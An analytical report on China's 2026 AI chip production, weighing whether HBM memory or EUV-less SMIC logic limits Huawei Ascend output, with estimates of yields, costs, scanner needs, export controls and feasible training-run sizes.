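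Huawei's own plans were also lower, according to a 2025 Bloomberg story that Gulf News carried as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. It gave a target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. The die total is close to the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of 1.5 million chips, but 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 two-die chips, and Epoch AI's mix needs about three million dies. Either Huawei roughly doubled its plans within a year or one of the reports confused dies with chips.

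### Other designers on the same production lines

Other Chinese chip companies add to the country's output, but they compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called that capacity a more immediate constraint in July than the ability to design chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese designers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 904,000 H100 equivalents by early 2026, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

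| Designer | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Huawei's share is 78%. Alibaba and Baidu have sold many chips, but each chip provides at most about 0.15 H100e. The table covers several years of sales and sorts chips by designer, so it includes the Ascends with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. It is a fair guide to each company's share, but it does not show how much computing power China can make in a year.

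Cambricon is growing fastest among the companies with usable figures. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, according to its annual report. Epoch AI subtracted the cheap chips for small devices and concluded that about 110,000 were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, which SMIC makes on its N+2 process. At 0.26 H100e each, they come to about 29,000 H100e. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, while JP Morgan expected SMIC to supply 300,000 to 350,000. If all of these chips performed like the 590, they would provide between 80,000 and 130,000 H100e. A stronger successor, the Siyuan 690, could raise the total, but Epoch AI did not expect large-scale production before the second half of 2026.

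Cambricon probably could not reach its target with Chinese memory. Each Siyuan 590 carries 80 GB of HBM, so 500,000 of them would need 40 million GB. Huawei's 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM use about 23 million GB, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's supply. That would leave about 7 million GB for all other Chinese designers combined, enough for fewer than 100,000 Siyuan 590s. Unless these companies switch to slower memory, as Huawei did, they probably add only about 20,000 H100e to China's strictly domestic output.

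Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of about two. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 for processes of 7 nm and below, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and call this conservative. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also estimates China's 2025 capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 22 nm and below, a much broader category. Huawei is adding two plants, whose ownership is unclear.

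New capacity takes a long time to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Wafers that SMIC started after about April 2026 will therefore count towards 2027 output.

### Reports from autumn 2026

The latest reports give no count of Ascend shipments, so 1.5 million remains a forecast. According to all of them, Huawei cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted this at its annual conference in September.

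ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, quotes Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that his company's share there had dropped to zero, so Huawei could have passed it without making many more chips.

SMIC announced record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Its factories were running close to full. But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the better-than-expected sales to AI-related power, memory and controller chips. Factories can make these chips on much older processes, so we can infer little from the record revenue about the lines that produce Ascend dies.

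The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If Huawei delivered them all in 2026, they would equal half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for the year, or two-thirds of the number expected to have Chinese HBM.

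## Is lithography or memory the tighter limit on output?

An AI chip needs working logic dies and enough memory to feed them, so whichever is scarcer sets the number of chips a company can finish. Economists call the scarcer input the binding constraint. For chips that use HBM,

finished chips = packaging yield × min(logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

An Ascend 910C takes two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei has enough dies for a million 910Cs but enough HBM for only 300,000, it can finish at most 300,000, and only more HBM would raise that number. The lack of EUV makes logic dies weaker and harder to produce, but it limits the number of finished chips only if the dies run out before the memory does.

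### Comparing the two supplies

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that memory is the tighter limit. They estimated that SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had HBM for. They gave a much lower figure for chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, which assumes that CXMT makes about two million stacks. They also note that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools. This is weaker evidence, because negotiators may leave out requests they expect the other side to refuse.

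In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald and Akula (2026) are more optimistic about Chinese memory. They expect about seven million units in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips. They call the units dies, but their arithmetic works only if the units are complete stacks. The table converts these estimates and two estimates of the logic supply to H100e.

| Limit on 2026 output | Estimate from | Chips it allows | H100e |
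|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | Epoch AI | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | 121,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–240,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Grunewald and Akula | 600,000 chips like the 910C | 470,000 |
| Logic dies | JP Morgan | about 720,000 Ascend 950s | 360,000 |
| Logic dies | Patel and colleagues | over 5 million 910Cs | 3.9 million |

Memory is the tighter limit in most pairings of these estimates. Die production is the tighter limit only when the highest memory estimate is paired with JP Morgan's forecast of enough dies for about 430,000 of the larger 910Cs.

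Most of the news from 2026 supports the lower memory estimates. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese HBM as still in early verification. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 that year, but in June Wang, Xie and Patel reported in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that it was still struggling to stabilise supply. They thought it might skip to the next generation, HBM3E. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to begin limited HBM3E production within two months. Even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too many for 2026. However, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT's HBM lines reach their planned size only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, its estimate would be four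 times higher.

Some analysts see logic as a serious limit too. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that SMIC's N+3 process works for phone chips but would have poor yields on the much larger dies of data-centre chips. Huawei's switch to smaller dies in the Ascend 950 partly addresses this problem. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained but does not rank them.

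### Splitting the gap with Nvidia

To see what causes the gap, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei can make using only Chinese HBM. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, after losses in production. Nvidia's chips also provide 2.7 times as much arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. Multiplied together, these give

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

This is close to 190, the ratio of 23 million to 121,000 H100e. The overall gap is much smaller, about 25 times, because it includes Ascends with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory.

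The second factor partly reflects the process node. Denser transistors let a designer fit more arithmetic units on a die and feed them from the same amount of memory. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 17.5 times as many as the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion. TSMC's process for Rubin is about twice as dense as N+3, and Rubin's two logic dies have roughly twice the area of Huawei's. Density and area together account for a factor of about four, which leaves another factor of about four for clock speed, power, number formats and circuit design.

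These causes overlap. Huawei probably shrank its dies because of SMIC's yields, and denser transistors also tend to use less power. The lack of EUV therefore probably explains more than the factor of two in density. But even if it explained the whole factor of 2.7, the 73-fold gap in memory would remain.

Epoch AI expects the memory factor to fall to 11 in 2028 as China's HBM production grows, and the other factor to rise to about 9 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chip. The product of the two would still be about 100. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add rather than multiply, memory accounts for about 80% of the gap in 2026 and would account for about half in 2028.

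Part of the ninefold factor, however, comes from an assumption about memory per chip rather than from better chipmaking. According to early reports, Rubin Ultra would have a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI assumes 256 GB because Nvidia is reportedly considering smaller configurations during the worldwide memory shortage. With a terabyte per chip, Nvidia could build only about a quarter as many chips from the same HBM. The factor would then fall to a little over 2, and the total gap to about 25.

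Nvidia's 2026 output is 71 times Huawei's when measured by memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips deliver slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so this gap comes entirely from the shortage of HBM. SMIC's older process therefore hardly matters this year for decode, which depends on bandwidth. By 2028, Nvidia is expected to have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei, and the total gap is expected to be 32 times.

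### Why Chinese HBM is scarce

CXMT makes large amounts of ordinary memory but little HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, and they expect about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei.

A stack of HBM requires several good memory dies and a successful assembly. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's yield at 35% for the dies and 70% for assembly, which gives

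0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Reuters reports a similar yield of 20 to 30% for CXMT's newer HBM3E, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

The HBM shortage is also partly a business decision. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns CXMT higher margins. According to Wang and colleagues, the company's prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM, though they expect the government to press CXMT to move more wafers into it. CXMT could not reverse the shortage quickly because it would need more equipment to convert its ordinary lines.

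EUV has little to do with the present memory shortage. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) compares CXMT with the American manufacturer Micron. CXMT's 1z memory process is good enough for HBM3. Micron made the next two generations, 1α and 1β, with DUV and multipatterning, and used EUV for only one layer of the generation after that. Zakaria concludes that CXMT can probably reach 1β without EUV. Wang and colleagues agree that CXMT's next generation is possible in principle without EUV, though harder to design and manufacture.

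The lack of EUV matters more from HBM4 onwards. Each stack sits on a base die that routes signals in and out, which SK Hynix and Samsung make with advanced logic processes. CXMT could use a memory process instead, but would lose an estimated 10% of the bandwidth. For HBM4E, the next generation, Zakaria expects trouble with both the base die and the memory dies above it.

HBM production depends on other foreign tools. Grunewald and Akula report that CXMT relies on stockpiled DUV immersion machines from ASML and on equipment from American and Japanese companies. They cite an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The US controls also cover tools that etch the vertical connections through each memory die, but Zakaria finds that Chinese suppliers already make adequate substitutes. The controls do not cover the machines that bond the dies together, but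 Wang and colleagues still consider stacking CXMT's main obstacle, because dies crack or warp and heat builds up between them. Solving these problems largely takes manufacturing experience, and even established suppliers have them with taller stacks.

### Using slower memory

Huawei's workaround is the 950PR, which needs no HBM. Its low bandwidth matters less in prefill, because the chip processes many prompt tokens together and does many calculations with each weight it fetches. The slowdown is greater in decode, where reading 40 GB of weights takes 25 milliseconds on a 950PR, compared with 10 on a 950DT. Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, and Epoch AI thinks American laboratories may well use it for prefill.

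If the 950PR's memory is in fact Chinese, the chip raises strictly domestic output in 2026 from 121,000 to about 500,000 H100e. Nvidia's output would then be about 46 times China's, down from about 190 times.

Once Huawei can build chips without HBM, the HBM shortage limits how many Ascends are good at decode but no longer limits the total, so logic matters more. If SMIC could really supply dies for five million chips, Huawei would have reason to build more than 750,000 950PRs, since it cannot meet demand. Perhaps it isn't building more because customers want few chips specialised for prefill, or because ordinary memory is also too scarce. Another possibility is that SMIC can make far fewer N+3 dies than Patel and colleagues estimated, since they based their figure on the older 910C. In that case, logic already limits the total number of chips, even though memory limits the number with HBM.

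Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that later Ascend chips will use slower memory. Those plans could change if HBM stays scarce.

### Smuggled memory

Grunewald and Akula describe one way foreign HBM reached China despite the controls. Taiwanese firms reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The rules restricted separate stacks but not memory already built into a chip, so these chips could enter China, where buyers could remove the HBM and reuse it. That trade may have stopped in 2025, but Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3, sometimes through foreign offices or in half-assembled modules. Reuters says memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

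Epoch AI tests an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

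Even 11% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that Huawei has enough logic dies and packaging capacity to use all this memory. The output would be almost three times the highest estimate of what Chinese logic could support in 2026, which was 3.9 million H100e, from Patel and colleagues. SMIC and Huawei's own factories will have expanded by 2028, but logic could easily become the tighter limit.

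### If China received EUV machines today

If ASML delivered EUV machines to SMIC in December 2026, SMIC would have to install them and develop a process around them, and Huawei would have to adapt its chip designs. Even if this took only a year, which would be very fast, the first chips would arrive in August 2028, based on JP Morgan's estimate of eight months from wafer to finished Ascend.

The EUV machines would do little for CXMT's HBM in that time, because its current processes don't need EUV and its main difficulty is stacking. Huawei would still have about an eleventh of Nvidia's usable HBM in 2028. If every Ascend made that year had twice the transistor density and arithmetic rate, the projected arithmetic gap for chips with Chinese HBM would fall from about 100-fold to 50-fold. In practice, only the last few months of production could benefit. The 32-fold gap in bandwidth would remain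 unless Huawei also got better memory.

If SMIC used EUV to replace the hardest multipatterning steps in N+3, it could help before a new generation of chips is ready. More good dies would let Huawei build more chips like the 950PR. Every extra 100,000 of these chips would add about 50,000 H100e, or 0.2% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

Foreign HBM could raise output much faster, because Huawei could package it with dies that SMIC already knows how to make. If Patel and colleagues are right about the supply of dies, enough HBM would have allowed Huawei to reach about 17% of Nvidia's output in 2026. If JP Morgan's lower forecast is right, extra HBM would mostly give Huawei's chips faster memory, without adding much arithmetic capacity. Foreign suppliers might also have little HBM to sell, since Wang and colleagues expect memory to remain scarce worldwide, potentially through 2028.

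EUV would become more valuable to China as its HBM supply improves. Huawei could then try to catch up by putting more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but Epoch AI points out that this could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers. If SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would have had seven years to learn to use it, and the gap in logic would probably be smaller today.

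## Does the lack of EUV cap China's output or only make it dearer?

If Chinese factories can make as many logic dies as they want by paying more for each one, the lack of EUV only raises their costs. It caps their output if they cannot get the lithography machines (known as scanners), spare parts or skilled capacity to expand production soon enough to matter, whatever they pay. The evidence suggests that the lack of EUV only raises costs at Huawei's 2026 volumes, by a small amount compared with the price of an AI chip, but it begins to look like a cap at the volumes needed to match Nvidia.

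### What the extra exposures do

The best physical evidence on SMIC's N+3 process comes from Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took it apart and compared it with a chip from TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV. Their transistor densities are similar, at 113.4 million per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. But SMIC's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which takes quadruple patterning, where the factory doubles the number of lines twice. TSMC's are about 40 nm apart and need only one doubling.

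Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports about 19 masks for the multipatterned layers of a 7 nm process without EUV, compared with about 10 for an early TSMC process with EUV. If a scanner printed only these layers, it would finish about half as many wafers. The real loss is smaller because many other layers need the same exposures with or without EUV.

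The extra passes also lower the yield. If each of the nine ruined 0.5% of the dies, together they would ruin about 4%. At 2% each, the loss would be 17%. The extra steps also take time, which is probably one reason an Ascend chip takes so much longer to make than similar chips at TSMC.

SMIC still has room to advance without EUV, but the added cost grows with each new process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next one, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but two more wiring layers might then need quadruple patterning. They expect N+5 to reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, at a much higher cost than rivals pay for similar density. SemiAnalysis describes quadruple patterning as the economic limit of DUV, but adds that it could produce even the 28 nm wire spacing of TSMC's 5 nm process.

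### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on a wafer at random. The share of dies without one is then

Y = exp(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, where 70% of the 1.37-square-centimetre dies work,

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

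The 12% yield for an 800-square-millimetre die is then exp(−8 × 0.26).

The 70% is an assumption, and the phone chip in the example comes from SMIC's older N+2 process. Tom's Hardware cites a better figure from SemiAnalysis for SMIC's 7 nm production: about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly double TSMC's level. The formula gives very different yields for these defect densities:

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² (phone) | 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 800 mm² |
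|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC, implied) | 91% | 76% | 63% | 57% |
| 0.14 (SMIC, SemiAnalysis) | 83% | 57% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.26 (Epoch AI's example) | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |

An Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, as much logic silicon as a single 800-square-millimetre die. But Huawei can have the small dies tested first and package only those that work. At the highest defect density in the table, the same wafer area then yields 2.8 times as many chips as it would with single large dies. Without that test, the chance that both dies in a package work would be 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%, so splitting the die would gain nothing.

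This resolves much of the dispute over whether N+3 suits AI chips. TechInsights objected that large dies would yield poorly, but that applies less to dies of 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights could still be right about low yields, since neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yield figures for N+3.

Reported yields for SMIC's advanced chips mean little without a die size. A 50% yield, for example, implies 0.5 defects per square centimetre for the phone die in the table but only 0.17 for an Ascend 950 die. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% at 7 nm, compared with 90% at TSMC. For 5 nm-class production, a Korean press report on the forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30%, while Wccftech relayed a disputed rumour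 of 60 to 70%.

### What low yields cost

There is also little public evidence on SMIC's wafer prices. The SemiWiki post forecast, before production began, that SMIC's 5 nm process would probably be priced 50% above TSMC's. Suppose that a TSMC wafer costs $10,000 and an N+3 wafer $15,000, and that each fits 140 dies of 400 square millimetres.

At a 35% yield, an N+3 wafer gives 49 working dies, which cost about $306 each, or $610 for the two in an Ascend 950. At a 76% yield, the TSMC wafer gives 106 working dies, which cost about $190 a pair. SMIC's dies cost roughly three times as much, but the difference is only about $420 per chip.

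Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At Epoch AI's conservative estimate of $15 per gigabyte, the chip's 96 GB of HBM would cost $1,440, more than twice as much as its logic dies. Even if only 10% of SMIC's dies worked, the chip's two logic dies would cost about $2,100.

A 20% die yield would be affordable for the Ascend 910B. At $15,000 a wafer, 16 working dies out of 80 would cost about $940 each, while Blablová and Rahman put the price of a 910B at around $16,000. This casts doubt on the common argument that production at such a low yield would make no financial sense, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* gave as one reason to doubt reports of a 20% yield. Failures after packaging are more expensive because they also waste the memory.

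The state could easily cover the difference. At $420 per chip, the extra cost for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026 is about $450 million. SMIC alone invested $8.1 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the latest phase of the Big Fund, China's main state fund for the chip industry, at $48 billion. That money has many other uses, including lithography research, but there is enough of it that low yields need not stop production.

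SMIC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) fell from 22.6% in late 2024 to 19.2% a year later. SMIC attributed the fall to depreciation of new equipment, according to TrendForce, while the Chinese news site Sina attributed it to poor 7 nm yields. But profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123% higher than a year earlier, as Ma reported. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes SMIC's pricing power partly to US sanctions, which leave Chinese AI companies with few other suppliers. Like SMIC's revenue, these figures mostly reflect older chips, so we can't tell from them whether N+3 is profitable by itself.

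### Electricity and performance per dollar

The lack of EUV more visibly limits what each chip can do. N+3 has half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, so an Ascend needs about twice the silicon area for the same number of transistors. Older transistors also tend to use more energy for the same work.

Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core is 20% faster and draws 1 watt. That makes Apple's core more than five times as efficient, but the manufacturing process explains only part of the difference. Apple's M1 core from 2020 draws about as much power as Huawei's and does 35% more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design.

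The gap looks smaller for AI chips. Blablová and Rahman list about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule for the Ascend 910C, 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 and 2.25 trillion for its newer B200. But many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, so these figures do not measure SMIC's process.

Cheap electricity could do little to offset the higher price of Chinese chips. Three 910Cs match the peak arithmetic rate of one B200 but draw 2,100 watts instead of 1,000. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them continuously for five years costs about $7,400, which is $3,900 more than running the B200. On Blablová and Rahman's estimates, the three 910Cs cost about $78,000 to buy and the B200 about $35,000. Free electricity for the 910Cs would offset about a sixth of that $43,000 difference, or a third if cooling and networking doubled the electricity bill. The supply of power may matter more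 than its price, since the Chinese chips need about twice as much of it for the same arithmetic.

Epoch AI compares the newer 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000:

| Per dollar | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 0.10 trillion operations per second | 0.34 trillion operations per second |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.2 GB per second | 0.2 GB per second |

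The B300 offers 3.4 times as much four-bit arithmetic for the money as the Ascend 950DT, but no more bandwidth. At these prices, the Ascend is a poor buy for work limited by arithmetic, such as training or prefill, but about as good as the B300 for work limited by bandwidth, such as decode. The four-bit comparison favours the B300. Its 16-bit rate is 2,500 trillion operations per second. If its 8-bit rate is double that, as on the H100, its advantage for the money falls to 2.5 times in 8-bit work.

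The result depends heavily on the Ascend's price, and Epoch AI says there is no authoritative figure. If the 60% price rise reported by the Straits Times comes on top of $20,000, the 950DT costs $32,000 and its bandwidth per dollar would be well below the B300's. But Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue is only $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million of them. That average may be low because the 950DT costs far more than Huawei's other chips, or because Huawei will keep many chips for its own use or ship fewer than expected.

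Blablová and Rahman conclude that the controls make frontier AI much more expensive for Chinese developers but do not prevent it. That conclusion fits the cost of computation better than the cost of dies. Expensive dies add a few hundred dollars to the cost of an Ascend, but each chip does less computation, so a buyer needs more chips, each with its own memory, packaging and network connections.

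### When the cost becomes a cap

Low yields hurt output more than cost, because every failed die has used up scanner time. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 contain 2.14 million dies. If a fifth of packages fail, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies. At 49 working dies per wafer, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month.

Estimates of SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below range from around 20,000 wafers a month to 60,000 for 2026. Patel and colleagues, who gave the higher figure, calculated that this capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC used it for nothing else. That should be enough for Huawei's present volume, but SMIC also makes phone chips and other companies' AI chips on the same lines. Capacity for N+3, one of these processes, may be much smaller than the total, which would help explain why Chinese chip designers are competing for it.

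China would need to make about 45 million Ascend 950s to match Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100e. At the same yields, that would take around 190,000 wafers a month, more than three times the highest estimate of SMIC's capacity.

To see how many scanners this would require, suppose that each exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and that an N+3 wafer has to pass through an immersion scanner 50 times. One scanner can then support

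200 × 20 × 30 / 50 = 2,400 wafers a month.

Huawei's 2026 output would occupy about two scanners. Matching Nvidia would take about 80, or about 50 with the lower defect density of 0.14.

China has more immersion scanners than that. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites an estimate that Chinese factories had imported about 343 from ASML by early 2026. Around 300 are from the NXT:1980i series or newer, and the AI Futures Project says one model in that series can make 7 nm chips. The estimate counts imports, so some of the machines may no longer be running. Most of the others presumably make memory and older logic chips, which China also needs.

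Nvidia's output is also growing, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Matching that with chips like the Ascend 950 would take about 350 scanners, nearly all the immersion machines China has imported from ASML. Better yields and denser chips would reduce the number, but China would also need enough memory, factories and trained engineers. At that scale, the lack of EUV caps China's output, because Chinese companies would have to give up most other advanced chipmaking or obtain many more scanners.

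For now, Chinese chipmakers can still buy some DUV machines. A report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that the restrictions on advanced DUV machines applied to particular Chinese companies, not the whole country. The AI Futures Project says China can still obtain one 7 nm-capable model, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch controls. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Chinese factories have also upgraded older scanners through secondary channels, according to Tom's Hardware.

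Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Scanners sold to a company outside the tightest restrictions could therefore end up making similar chips. Hua Hong would probably start with lower yields than SMIC, though, because it lacks SMIC's years of production experience.

The MATCH Act would ban both sales and servicing, so it could cap China's output sooner, rather than only raise its cost. Huxiu reports that the bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates and remote support. Tom's Hardware quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, as saying that the company can service most of its machines in China but already cannot supply spare parts of US origin that fall under export controls.

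ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that the machines would keep running because other technicians would take over. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but second-hand parts and China's own engineers could plausibly keep many scanners working. Huxiu expects the damage to build up gradually, as lenses and light sources wear out and alignment becomes less accurate. Poor alignment does more harm in multipatterning, because each pass has to line up with the earlier ones. If scanners went from working 90% of the time to 70%, output would fall by 22%, before counting any loss of yield.

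Congress may vote in mid-December on attaching the bill to the annual defence act. The bill would give allies 150 days to match the US restrictions before Washington applied them to the allies' equipment, Stanciuc reports. If Congress passes the bill and the ban holds, China's advanced production would depend on keeping its existing scanners running until Chinese replacements are ready, which the AI Futures Project expects around 2035.

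## How large a training run could Chinese-made chips carry?

On paper, the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 could carry a training run about five times the size of Grok 4's, the largest on public record. The largest runs developers have documented on Chinese chips are about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. One reason for the difference is that no developer gets more than a small share of the chips. Another is that it is hard to keep tens of thousands of Ascends busy on a single task.

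### The calculation

The size of a training run is

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Take 100,000 Ascend 950s, each with an 8-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (one petaFLOP/s). At 35% utilisation, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 60% of Grok 4's run. Huawei's whole output for 2026, 880,000 H100e, would perform

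880,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

in the same time. That is about half of what the trend in frontier runs implies for December 2026.

The calculation for the whole output uses the H100's 16-bit rate, the more cautious choice for training. If the 950's 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate, as on the H100, the 100,000 chips would perform only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the whole output would reach about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is less than double the 16-bit figure because the 910C gains no speed from 8-bit arithmetic.

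The results also depend on utilisation and on how many chips one developer can get. For a run of 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic:

| Share of Huawei's 2026 output | H100e | 10% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 220,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 880,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

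A run's total FLOP grows in proportion to its length. Over nine months, about the longest that makes sense, a developer with a tenth of the output could reach 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. But the leaders are lengthening their runs too. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, though its 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, a Chinese developer could no longer make up for having fewer chips by training for longer than its rivals.

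The bottom row of the table assumes that every chip is ready on the first day. Huawei makes them throughout the year, so a run that waited for the last of them could not start until 2027. By the time it finished, the trend for frontier runs would be about 1.7 times higher than in December 2026. Epoch AI thinks developers can start earlier and add new chips during the run, with some engineering effort. Including all the Ascends Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 would bring the total to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the December 2026 trend, but only if all three years of chips worked on one run.

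Some of these chips may also be poorly suited to training. Half of the 2026 Ascends are 950PRs, which have slower memory. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) found that arithmetic usually limits training more than memory access does, so the 950PR might do reasonably well. If developers still used the 950PRs only for inference, the other chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM could perform only 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, less than Grok 4's training run used.

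### What a developer would have to give up

The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia amount to about 9% of Huawei's 2026 output. At 35% utilisation, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or in about seven months with 16-bit. DeepSeek could therefore plausibly use Chinese-designed chips to match a frontier run from mid-2025, provided it used that data centre for nothing else during the run.

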